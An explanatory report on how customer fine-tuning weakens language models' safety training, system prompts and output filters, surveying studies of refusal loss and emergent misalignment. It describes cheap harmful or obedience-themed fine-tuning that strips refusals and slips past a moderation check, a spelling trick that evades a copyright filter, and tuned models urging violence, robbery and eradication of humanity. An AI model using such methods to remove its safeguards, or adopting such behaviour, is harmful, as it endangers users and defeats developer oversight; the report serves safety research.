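# Whether safety training and output filters survive further fine-tuning of language models

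## What are safety training, system prompts and output filters, and what can fine-tuning change?

Large language models are programs that write text by predicting it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The companies that develop these models limit their output in three main ways. Safety training changes the model itself so that it declines certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon or the full text of a copyrighted novel. A system prompt is a set of instructions placed before the user's message. An output filter is a separate program that checks the generated text and can block it before the user reads it.

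Customers then fine-tune many of these models, which means they train them further on a smaller dataset. A law firm, for example, might fine-tune a model to draft contracts in its house style. In this report, the aligned model is the one the developer released, and the tuned model is the version produced by the customer's training. Whether safety training, system prompts and output filters still work on a tuned model depends first on which part of the system each one is in.

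### From pretraining to an aligned model

In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a huge body of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that it gets better at predicting the next token. The result is a base model, which does little more than continue text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of two models asked to complete a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then rambles on about governors, gambling law and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training of the kind described below, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

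To get that second kind of answer, the developer first collects example prompts with good answers and trains the model to predict the answers. The loss (the quantity that training reduces) is the same as in pretraining, except that the developer excludes the prompt's tokens so that the model learns to write answers rather than prompts.

The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI's InstructGPT established the usual procedure. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports using about 13,000 prompts for the example answers, 33,000 for the human comparisons and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. Contractors ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt. OpenAI then trained a second model, the reward model, to score the preferred answers higher. The gap between two answers' scores determines the predicted chance that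 a person would prefer the higher-scoring one, which is about 88% for a gap of two points. In the last step, the language model writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

This procedure is not specific to safety. OpenAI told InstructGPT's labellers to put helpfulness to the user first when producing the training data, even where a request might be harmful. A model learns to refuse when its developer includes refusals in the example answers, or when the people comparing answers prefer a refusal. Developers soon used RLHF to teach models to refuse, and training pipelines have grown since. The recipe for Tülu 3, which Lambert helped to write, has roughly a million example answers, a million preference pairs and a final stage on about 10,000 problems whose answers a program can check.

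The quantity that RLHF maximises is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y) \,\big] \;-\; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where π is the model in training, x a prompt, y an answer that the model writes and r the reward model's score. The first term is the average score of the model's answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood after the example answers. The KL divergence measures that movement: it is zero when both models give every answer the same probability, and it grows when the model in training often writes things the reference model would almost never write. The number β sets the price of each unit of movement.

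The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates human judgement. Without the penalty, training tends to produce badly written text that the reward model scores highly. Lambert's examples are repeated passages, sudden changes of language and tidy mathematical reasoning that ends in a very wrong answer.

The objective has an exact solution, which helps in understanding what safety training leaves behind:

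$$\pi_\star(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\, r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best model under this objective is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. (Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one.) Suppose that, for some harmful request, the reference model refuses 20% of the time and helps 80% of the time, and the reward model gives a refusal 1 and a helpful answer 0. The best model then refuses about 40% of the time with β at 1, 93% of the time with β at 0.25, and almost always with β at 0.1. The chance of a helpful answer doesn't reach zero at any positive value of β. Real training only approximates this solution, and developers add other stages, but this kind of training still makes an answer improbable without removing it.

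### What the customer's training rewards

Ordinary fine-tuning goes back to the method of the example answers. The customer supplies pairs of prompts and answers, and training lowers this loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{Z}} \; \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here θ stands for the weights and 𝒵 for the customer's dataset. For each token of each answer, the formula adds the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that token, given the prompt and the answer so far. A token assigned a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one assigned 0.9 adds 0.11. Training lowers this loss, so it pushes the model towards writing the customer's answers word for word.

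Neither the reward model nor the reference model appears in this formula. Suppose a company tunes a model on 1,600 summaries of invoices, and two possible sets of weights give identical probabilities to every word of those summaries, but one produces a model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent and the other produces a model that explains it. Both sets have the same loss because the formula sums only over the summaries. Refusals affect the loss only if the company includes some among the training answers.

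Lambert shows that minimising the fine-tuning loss is equivalent to minimising a KL divergence between the model and the distribution that produced the training answers. The loss therefore penalises the model for differing from the customer's data but not for moving away from the aligned model, whereas RLHF penalises movement away from its reference model.

The small size of the run keeps a tuned model near its starting point. Training begins from the aligned model's weights, takes small steps and usually stops early. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical recipe of 200 steps with eight examples each. Such settings limit how far the weights move overall, but they don't determine which behaviours change. The formula alone doesn't determine whether refusals weaken, because it has no term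 that protects them and, with harmless data, no term that targets them. Any change is a side effect of learning something else, and Cao and colleagues found that harmless data can weaken refusals in this way.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model, which takes a lot of memory and produces a complete new copy of the model for each task. Most customers now use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which needs less memory and storage. Hu, Shen and colleagues developed it at Microsoft and described it in *LoRA* (2021).

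A language model consists largely of matrices, rectangular tables of weights. LoRA leaves each original matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r, the rank, is small. In practice, BA is also multiplied by a constant scaling factor. Training changes only A and B. B starts as all zeros, so BA is zero and the tuned model is initially identical to the aligned one.

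For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights. LoRA with a rank of 16 adjusts 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072, or 1/128 as many. The reduction can be far larger. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues used a rank of 4 on some of the matrices and shrank the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

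The adapter (the pair A and B) is small, but it has plenty of room for what customers usually want to teach. Even at rank 1, an adapter for the eight-billion-weight Llama 3.1 has about three million parameters. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA can learn as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction datasets. LoRA falls behind when the dataset is too large for the adapter's capacity and, in some settings, when each training step uses a large batch of examples. It also does worse, even on small datasets, when the adapter covers only the attention matrices, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another.

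LoRA leaves W unchanged, so removing the adapter restores the aligned model exactly. But while the adapter is in place, the model's behaviour depends on the sum W + BA. The low rank of BA restricts the form of the change to each matrix, but does not guarantee that refusals will be unaffected. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that LoRA and full fine-tuning produce weight matrices with very different structure, so a safety result for one may not hold for the other.

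### Tuning through a provider, and tuning released weights

A customer who fine-tunes a model through its provider never handles the weights. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes how the customer sends data through a programming interface and the provider updates the model on its own machines. OpenAI's service is a useful example because its documentation is public, but the company is closing it. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027.

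The job has four steps, which OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets out:

1. **Upload.** The customer sends a file with one example per line, each holding a prompt and the desired answer. Ten examples are the minimum, and OpenAI suggests starting with fifty.
2. **Training.** The customer chooses a model and a training method, and OpenAI runs the training. It saves a copy of the model after each pass through the data and keeps the last three.
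3. **Evaluation.** The customer compares the tuned model with the original on examples held back from training. OpenAI runs a safety check of its own and can block a model that fails.
4. **Serving.** The tuned model gets an identifier, and the customer sends requests to it through the same interface as to any other model.

LoRA makes hosting fine-tuned models cheap, since one server can hold one copy of the original model and many customers' adapters.

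These steps don't include RLHF. Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025) point out in *SafeTuneBed* that providers align a model once, at great expense, and don't repeat the work for each customer. The service therefore relies on the assumption that the model will keep refusing the same requests after the customer's training. A check during evaluation can catch some of the cases where it stops refusing, but doesn't restore the refusals.

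When a model's weights are released, users can download it and fine-tune it on their own hardware. The training can be identical to fine-tuning through a provider, down to the loss and the adapter, but nobody else inspects the data or the result. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models released this way as trained to follow its safety policies "by default". Because OpenAI could promise only this default behavior, it also made its own maliciously tuned versions before release to see how dangerous the larger model could become in biology, chemistry and hacking.

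Mistakes are also harder to undo once the public has downloaded a model's weights. A provider can stop serving a tuned model that turns out to be harmful, but nobody can roll back every downloaded copy. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes this last point from an earlier edition of the International AI Safety Report.

### Where each control sits

The table puts these pieces together. A hosted model is one that runs on the provider's machines.

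| Control | Where it sits | Can fine-tuning alter it? | Who can switch it off on a hosted model? | Who can switch it off with released weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | In the model's weights | Yes. Fine-tuning changes these weights or adds to them. | There is no switch, but a customer's data can weaken it, deliberately or by accident. | Anyone who trains the model further |
| System prompt | In the text ahead of the user's message | It can't alter the wording. It can alter how closely the model follows it. | Whoever wrote it: the provider for its own instructions, the customer for the rest | Whoever runs the model |
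| Output filter | In a separate program that checks the generated text | It can't alter the program. It can alter the text that the program has to judge. | The provider for its own filter, the customer for any filter it added | Whoever runs the model |

A chat model receives a conversation as one long run of tokens, in which special markers separate the system prompt, which comes first, from the user's messages and the model's replies. Developers use the system prompt to supply facts such as the date, set a tone or correct a behaviour they dislike, and some providers add higher-level instructions of their own that users may never see. Fine-tuning doesn't change the wording of any of these instructions, but it can change how the model responds to them. A base model has no particular tendency to treat the first stretch of text as orders. Training put that tendency into the chat model's weights,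 which fine-tuning changes. If a customer's fine-tuning examples contain no system prompt, or the answers in them disregard it, the resulting model may follow such instructions less reliably.

An output filter is more independent of the model, because its rules or weights are separate. But fine-tuning can change the text that the filter checks. For example, if a filter looks for long word-for-word matches with known books, and a customer fine-tunes the model to write in an altered spelling, the filter will work as designed but find no match.

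Hosting a model protects its output filter much more than its safety training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people with a model's weights can undo its safety training and remove code meant to prevent harmful uses. Customers of a hosted model cannot remove its filter because they have no access to the machine it runs on. But if the provider sells fine-tuning, they can still change the weights, which can undo the safety training.

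### Refusing and reciting

A model's weights determine its behaviour, but they can also store some passages of its training text in a form from which the text can be reproduced. This is called memorisation, and it happens because pretraining rewards the model for predicting the exact next token. Extraction is getting the model to output memorised text, exactly or nearly so.

Models store memorised text in their weights, but whether a user can extract it depends on what the user types, how many attempts they make and which controls are in place. A model might hold a whole chapter of a novel and never reproduce it for someone who asks for a plot summary, but continue the chapter for pages when given its opening sentence. A long passage that the model reproduces word for word is strong evidence of memorisation if the prompt didn't contain it. If the model doesn't produce the text, the text may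 be absent from the weights, or the tester may have used the wrong prompt.

Safety training can block extraction without changing what the model has memorised. The solution to the RLHF objective, for instance, lowers the probability of a recitation but leaves it above zero. O'Brien and colleagues quote a similar conclusion from Jain and colleagues (2023), that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities and tends to add a thin "wrapper" over them, which a little more training can remove. If stored text behaves like a capability in this respect (an assumption that needs its own evidence), a customer's fine-tuning could bring back passages that the customer never supplied.

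A model can also memorise the customer's own file. OpenAI warns its customers about this as a form of overfitting, in which the model stores the examples and fails to learn the general pattern. A model that recites the file is repeating what it has just learned, so to show that fine-tuning has released older text, a tester needs passages that were in the pretraining data but not in that file.

Researchers can test whether a tuned model still refuses harmful requests and whether it now recites source texts. They usually measure refusal by harmful compliance, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers with the help requested. To test for recitation, they have to compare the model's output with the source texts. The two behaviors overlap, because developers train models to decline some requests for copyrighted text, and a model that has stopped refusing in general may have stopped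 refusing those too. But a tuned model could also turn down every request for a weapon or a computer virus and still continue a novel from its first line, because a request to carry on with a story doesn't look harmful.

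## How much does fine-tuning weaken a model's safety behaviour?

In 2023, shortly after OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, researchers at Princeton University, Virginia Tech and IBM tested how much fine-tuning weakens a model's safety behaviour. They fine-tuned that model through OpenAI's service, and also Llama-2-7b-Chat, a model with seven billion weights that Meta had released for download (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2024, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*). Both models are now old, but later studies still use two of the same training sets and compare models before and after tuning in the same basic way.

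The test used 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibit, such as malware and fraud. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5. The system prompt was the same before and after tuning, so a change of instructions can't explain the results.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after |
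|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 identity-changing examples | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (benign) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (benign) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (benign, with images) | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

The harmful examples paired prohibited requests with answers that complied. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten of them removed most of its refusals and cost less than 20 US cents. For Llama 2, training on ten examples took only five updates to the weights. The test included none of the training requests, so the models had learned to comply in general rather than memorising ten answers. OpenAI and Meta had used thousands or millions of examples for safety training.

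The identity-changing examples gave the model an identity defined by obedience. They contained nothing harmful, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of them. They took longer to weaken GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety behaviour, with a harmfulness rate of 7.3% after three epochs (passes through the data), 49.1% after five and 87.3% after ten.

Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of everyday requests with helpful answers. Training on either for one epoch weakened safety much less than training on the harmful data, but this result is the relevant one for ordinary customers, who don't want to weaken the model's safety behaviour. The harmfulness rate rose further when Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on Alpaca with a higher learning rate (larger steps) and smaller batches than Meta recommends. Extra epochs didn't reliably raise it.

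### 138 models tuned on harmless data

A much larger experiment from November 2026 covers only the benign case. Cao and colleagues tuned eight downloadable chat models, with 8 to 32 billion weights each, on five harmless datasets. Alpaca, its programming counterpart Code-Alpaca, and Dolly are instruction-style datasets, which contain varied requests with direct answers. GSM8K and MedQA are task-style datasets, which each contain one kind of problem. GSM8K has school mathematics problems and MedQA has medical exam questions.

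Cao and colleagues repeated each run with three random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the order of the training examples. They used LoRA to tune eight models on five datasets, which made 120 runs across the three seeds. They also fully fine-tuned two of the models on the instruction-style datasets, which added 18 runs, for a total of 138 tuned models.

Each model then answered 288 harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. Two other language models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, labelled every answer as a refusal, a deflection (a lecture or a safe alternative), compliance or incoherent text, and no human checked the labels. The two sets of labels agreed on whether an answer complied in 98.7% of cases after LoRA and 93.3% after full fine-tuning, where the answers were less fluent. The figures for harmful compliance below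 use Qwen3.8-27B's labels.

These percentages aren't comparable with those of Qi and colleagues, who counted only answers with the highest harm score. Cao and colleagues' judges counted partial help as compliance, even when it came with a warning.

Harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 tuned models. The type of data accounts for most of the split:

- With LoRA on instruction-style data, 63 of 72 models crossed the 10-point line.
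- With LoRA on task-style data, 3 of 48 did.
- With full fine-tuning, which used only instruction-style data, all 18 did.

All 90 runs on instruction-style data raised harmful compliance. The nine that fell short of the 10-point threshold, which is a convenient cutoff, still raised it by 2 to 10 points. The table gives the range of harmful compliance for each model.

| Model | Aligned | LoRA, instruction-style data | LoRA, task-style data | Full fine-tuning, instruction-style data |
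|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% | 0.3–1.4% | 53.5–84.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23.3–33.7% | 1.4–3.8% | 40.6–70.8% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46.2–91.7% | 21.9–28.1% | not run |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 9.7–23.6% | 1.7–5.9% | not run |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 6.9–47.6% | 0.3–35.8% | not run |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 10.1–35.8% | 0.7–1.7% | not run |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% | 0.3–1.0% | not run |
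| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7% | 11.1–21.9% | 0.3–2.8% | not run |

The aligned version of Llama-3.1-8B complied with 2 of the 288 requests. After LoRA fine-tuning on 1,600 Alpaca examples, it complied with 170 (59.0%) under one seed and 99 (34.4%) under another. Compliance ranged from 34.0% to 57.6% across seeds after training on Dolly, and from 35.8% to 42.7% after Code-Alpaca. After the same amount of training on GSM8K, the model complied with only one request under each seed, and after MedQA with three or four. When asked how to rob a bank, the aligned model refused, one of the Alpaca versions began a numbered plan, and a GSM8K version refused.

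Full fine-tuning took Llama-3.1-8B further, to between 73.6% and 83.0% on Alpaca and as high as 84.4% on Dolly. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern. However, comparing these two common recipes doesn't isolate the effect of updating every weight, because they used different learning rates and the LoRA adapters covered only the attention matrices. Thinking Machines found that LoRA learns less well in that setting.

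The change also came early, so a customer can't assume a short run is safe. Cao and colleagues tested one seed of each LoRA run at intermediate points. Among the runs that ended with weaker refusals, harmful compliance had risen by a median of 9 points after 25 steps (200 examples), 18 points after 50 steps, and 22 points at the end, after 200 steps.

### Is task-style data safe?

Fine-tuning on GSM8K raised OLMo-2-13B's harmful compliance from 1.0% to between 24.3% and 35.8%, depending on the seed, which was a larger increase than Code-Alpaca caused in the same model. The experiment's results for GSM8K and MedQA otherwise look reassuring.

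Other studies found more such cases. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that harmful requests succeeded more often against Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B after training on GSM8K, on code, and on SST2, a dataset for classifying text as positive or negative. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B after LoRA training on GSM8K, though a smaller one than after training on harmful data. The Llama-3.1-8B result is hard to reconcile with that of Cao and colleagues, who found 0.3% harmful compliance in the same model after training on GSM8K. Since the model, dataset and general method match, the disagreement must come from the training settings, the test requests or the scoring.

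Task-style data probably carry a lower risk on average. A customer with such data still has to test the tuned model, because neither the type of data nor the model's record on a different task is enough to show whether fine-tuning has weakened its safety behaviour.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but Cao and colleagues left such models out of their main results. They did test one, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which complied with 44% of the harmful requests before any fine-tuning. After training on instruction-style data, it almost entirely stopped writing out its reasoning. Because the judges were reading different kinds of text before and after training, the change in compliance did not measure refusal alone.

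### How stable is a safety score?

The two Alpaca results for Llama-3.1-8B, 34.4% and 59.0%, came from runs that differed only in their random seed. Across the LoRA runs, results from the three seeds for each model and dataset differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. In 4 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, only some of the seeds crossed the 10-point line.

An earlier study, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), focused mainly on this instability. The team, working at Canada's National Research Council on behalf of the Canadian AI Safety Institute, tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on Alpaca and Dolly for five epochs, with five seeds each. They then measured what share of the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, which cover 44 categories, each model fulfilled.

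Fraser and colleagues varied several things that a researcher might consider unimportant:

- **Repeated tests of one model.** Language models usually choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At a temperature of 0.7, five tests of the same model gave different scores, and the spread was generally wider for tuned models than for untuned ones.
- **The training seed.** In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B after four epochs on Dolly could score 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. The gap amounts to about 40 of the 440 requests.
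- **Temperature.** The tuned Llama models had higher average scores at 0.7 than at zero, where the randomness is switched off. The Mistral models showed no clear difference.

One fine-tuned Llama model, given a request for abuse aimed at Asian students, rebuked the user in one test and wrote the abuse in another. A tester who tried the request only once could have recorded either result.

The size of the losses in this study may be unreliable. Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned, but their links lead to the versions without "Instruct" in the name, which are the developers' base models. If they used those versions, the models had little safety training to lose. The variation between seeds and between repeated tests would still be real.

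Variation between training seeds is easy to overlook because the usual error bars don't include it. When Qwen3-14B was fine-tuned with LoRA on Code-Alpaca, three seeds gave 10.1%, 13.2% and 35.8%. A developer who ran only the first would report 10.1%, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 14% based on 288 test requests. That interval covers only the choice of test requests, not the effect of training the model again, and the 35.8% run is more than 20 points above its upper end.

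A single number can describe one tuned model under one set of test conditions reasonably well, but it is weak evidence about how a dataset or training method affects models in general. To measure that general effect, a study needs to use several seeds, repeat its tests, and test the aligned model before tuning under the same conditions. The system prompt alone can change this baseline. Qi and colleagues measured harmfulness rates between 0% and 5.5% for GPT-3.5 Turbo before any tuning, depending on the system prompt.

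Even a stable score doesn't measure how harmful the answers are. Fraser and colleagues measured the toxicity of replies to hate-speech requests. Some replies counted as compliant were close to harmless, while others were extremely abusive. Fine-tuning Mistral-7B on the Dolly dataset raised both the average and the maximum toxicity.

### Open models and hosted models

Most of the evidence on benign fine-tuning comes from open models of modest size, including all 138 of Cao and colleagues' tuned models and the models in *Unforgotten Safety* and *RefusalGuard*. There is less evidence from models that customers can tune only through a provider, and the findings conflict.

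In 2023, fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset clearly weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. Two years later, Fraser and colleagues used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca and Dolly. The tuned models fulfilled fewer unsafe requests on average than the original, although the scores varied a lot between runs. The training log recorded a safety check by OpenAI, and Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added further protections, during training or when the model answers, that outsiders can't see. The result is encouraging about the service, but it is weak evidence of what fine-tuning alone would have done to the model's weights.

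The tuned GPT-4o-mini was not safer in every respect. When it did answer a hate-speech request, its text was sometimes more toxic than anything the original model had produced, and one response contained a death threat.

### Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

The studies above count how often a model helps with harmful requests, but fine-tuning can also change how a model responds to harmless ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a version of which appeared in *Nature* in January 2026, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect Betley and colleagues named emergent misalignment. According to Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way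 to make quick money and advocated the eradication of humanity. Models trained on matched control data didn't develop this behaviour.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced and extended this finding in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each question they produced a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one, and they fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set. They then gave the tuned models 44 unrelated prompts and counted the answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

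Fine-tuning on any of the sets of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, while fine-tuning on the sets of correct answers did not. When asked for ways to make money fast, a model fine-tuned only on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Wrong advice had a stronger effect than insecure code, and subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones. In a dataset of fixed size, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, compared with 75% for code.

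Emergent misalignment is a different effect from the loss of refusals. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests, and it became misaligned to a similar degree. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) report a consistent result in *An Emergent Mirage*. They made an open model, Qwen2.5-14B, misaligned by training it on risky financial advice. It gave harmful answers to ordinary questions, but a standard test using harmful requests showed no strong change. A tester who measures only compliance with harmful requests could therefore miss emergent misalignment.

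Wang and colleagues looked for a cause inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable theme. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had grown most after training on wrong answers, then strengthened or weakened these while the model wrote. Ten had an especially strong influence. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona", is most active on text in which morally dubious characters speak. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the misaligned versions.

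One explanation is that a model learns during pretraining to imitate many kinds of characters, including villains. If a customer fine-tunes it on bad advice, writing like a villain makes the training answers more probable and so lowers the loss. Fine-tuning therefore strengthens that character, and the model also takes on the villain's other behaviour.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening single features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

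If fine-tuning mainly strengthens a character that was already there, a little training in the other direction might weaken it again. Wang and colleagues took the version of GPT-4o they had trained on insecure code and trained it for 35 more steps of four examples each. Training on secure code lowered the misalignment score to 0.1%, and training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to programming, lowered it to 0.5%. However, some other misaligned behaviours hadn't returned to their original level after 180 steps. The version retrained on health advice was also more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

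### The dispute over emergent misalignment

Critics accept that the malicious answers occur. They disagree about how common the answers are and what they reveal about the model.

Estimates of how much fine-tuning weakens safety behaviour depend partly on how answers are scored. Most studies have a language model score each answer, then count the answers that fall below a threshold. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored one fixed set of answers with different judges and slightly different rules, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. A difference of that size between two studies may therefore come entirely from the scoring method.

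Gupta and colleagues also tuned Llama-3.1-8B on odd but harmless data. Of the model's coherent responses, 5.9% were misaligned after tuning on unpopular aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after tuning on scatological text. The earlier experiments used correct answers as controls, which rule out fine-tuning itself as the cause. But an aligned model already writes text like those correct answers, while insecure code and bad advice are unusual for it, so these controls can't separate the effect of wrongness from the effect of strangeness. Using strange but harmless answers as a control makes that possible, and the results from Gupta and colleagues suggest that strangeness accounts for some of the misalignment, at least in a small model.

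Rao and colleagues found that a similarly quick recovery in their Qwen model depended largely on answer length. The model seemed to recover after about 40 examples of safe financial advice, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared. This doesn't refute the result for GPT-4o, which is a different model with different repair data. But it means that a sudden recovery could partly be a response to the form of the new answers, so it isn't safe to assume that a few dozen good examples will repair any model.

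The broadest comparison so far comes from Domingues and colleagues at ETH Zürich, who tuned eight open models on 13 datasets with LoRA and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. They left out test questions from the same field as the training data and tuned control models on the same prompts with good answers. For each kind of misbehaviour they calculated

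$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

where r is the rate before tuning and r′ the rate after it. If a behaviour rises from 50% to 75%, Δ is 0.5, because tuning has used up half of the room for it to get worse. The control models stayed close to zero, which supports the view that emergent misalignment is real and depends on the content of the answers.

The effect varied widely between models. The average Δ was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B and between 0.197 and 0.236 for four other models. The two newest models were the most resistant, with 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Both extremes are hard to interpret. Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points on general ability tests, so some of its bad answers may reflect lost competence. Qwen3.8-27B may have been protected by its unusual design, because the LoRA adapters reached only some of the parts that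 relate tokens to one another. Each combination had only one seed, which is a weakness because refusals depend heavily on the seed.

Insecure code, the dataset that started this line of research, had little visible effect on these open models. On the eight questions that most studies take from Betley and colleagues, its average misalignment rate was 0.00, compared with 0.18 for incorrect financial advice. The wider test still showed a change after insecure code, with a Δ of 0.18 for discrimination. The striking results with insecure code come from GPT-4o, whose weights outsiders can't inspect, so only OpenAI could look for the persona features in that model.

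Domingues and colleagues consider the cause unsettled. The persona account is one explanation. Some researchers think the model infers an intent or context from the training data, and others point to properties of the training process. Each group has tested its explanation on its own models and datasets, so the results don't yet show which is right.

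## Why do refusals weaken when the training data are harmless?

When a fine-tuned model explains how to rob a bank, it may have lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. Or its internal state may still mark the request as harmful, but no longer trigger a refusal. The model complies either way, but in the first case a developer has to teach the distinction again, while in the second they only have to reconnect it to refusal. Cao and colleagues studied 138 tuned models to find out which had happened.

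### How a frozen probe works

As a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe is a simple classifier that scores one such list by multiplying each number by a fixed weight and adding up the results. Cao and colleagues fitted probes that give harmful requests a high score and harmless requests a low one.

They fitted the probes on the aligned models, using 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests, and kept 288 more of each for testing. They then applied the same probes, unchanged, to the tuned models. This tests whether a tuned model encodes the distinction between harmful and harmless requests in the same way as the aligned one. A new probe fitted to the tuned model might find the distinction in a different form, which would show only that the information was still there.

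Cao and colleagues measured the model's activations at two tokens in the prompt. The first is the last token of the request, by which point the model has processed everything the user asked for. The second is the last token before the answer, which comes at the end of a few markers that signal the start of the model's turn. The model computes the first word of its answer from the activations at this second token.

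They used two measures. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It depends only on the ranking, so it can stay near 1 while the two groups move much closer together. The other measure captures the distance between them:

$$d' = \frac{\text{mean harmful score} - \text{mean harmless score}}{\text{typical spread of scores within a group}}$$

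Retention is the tuned model's d′ divided by the aligned model's. A retention of 1 means the frozen probe separates the groups as well as it did in the aligned model, and 0.5 means half the separation is left.

### The distinction survives, but fades before the answer

| | Last token of the request | Last token before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest AUROC in any tuned model | 0.9987 | 0.981 |
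| Median retention where refusal weakened | 1.03 | 0.38 |
| Median retention where refusal held | 1.01 | 0.87 |
| Harmful requests the probe misses where refusal weakened | at most 3% | 39% (median) |

"Weakened" here means that harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points. At the last token of the request, harmful and harmless requests remained separable in all 138 models, including the version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Forgetting this distinction therefore doesn't explain the lost refusals, at least as far as a linear probe can measure.

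Just before the answer, the representations of harmful requests moved towards those of harmless requests, which did not move. On a scale where 0 is the aligned model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones, the bank robbery request scored 1.02 in the aligned Llama-3.1-8B, 0.52 in the version fine-tuned on Alpaca, which answered it, and 1.01 in the version fine-tuned on GSM8K, which refused.

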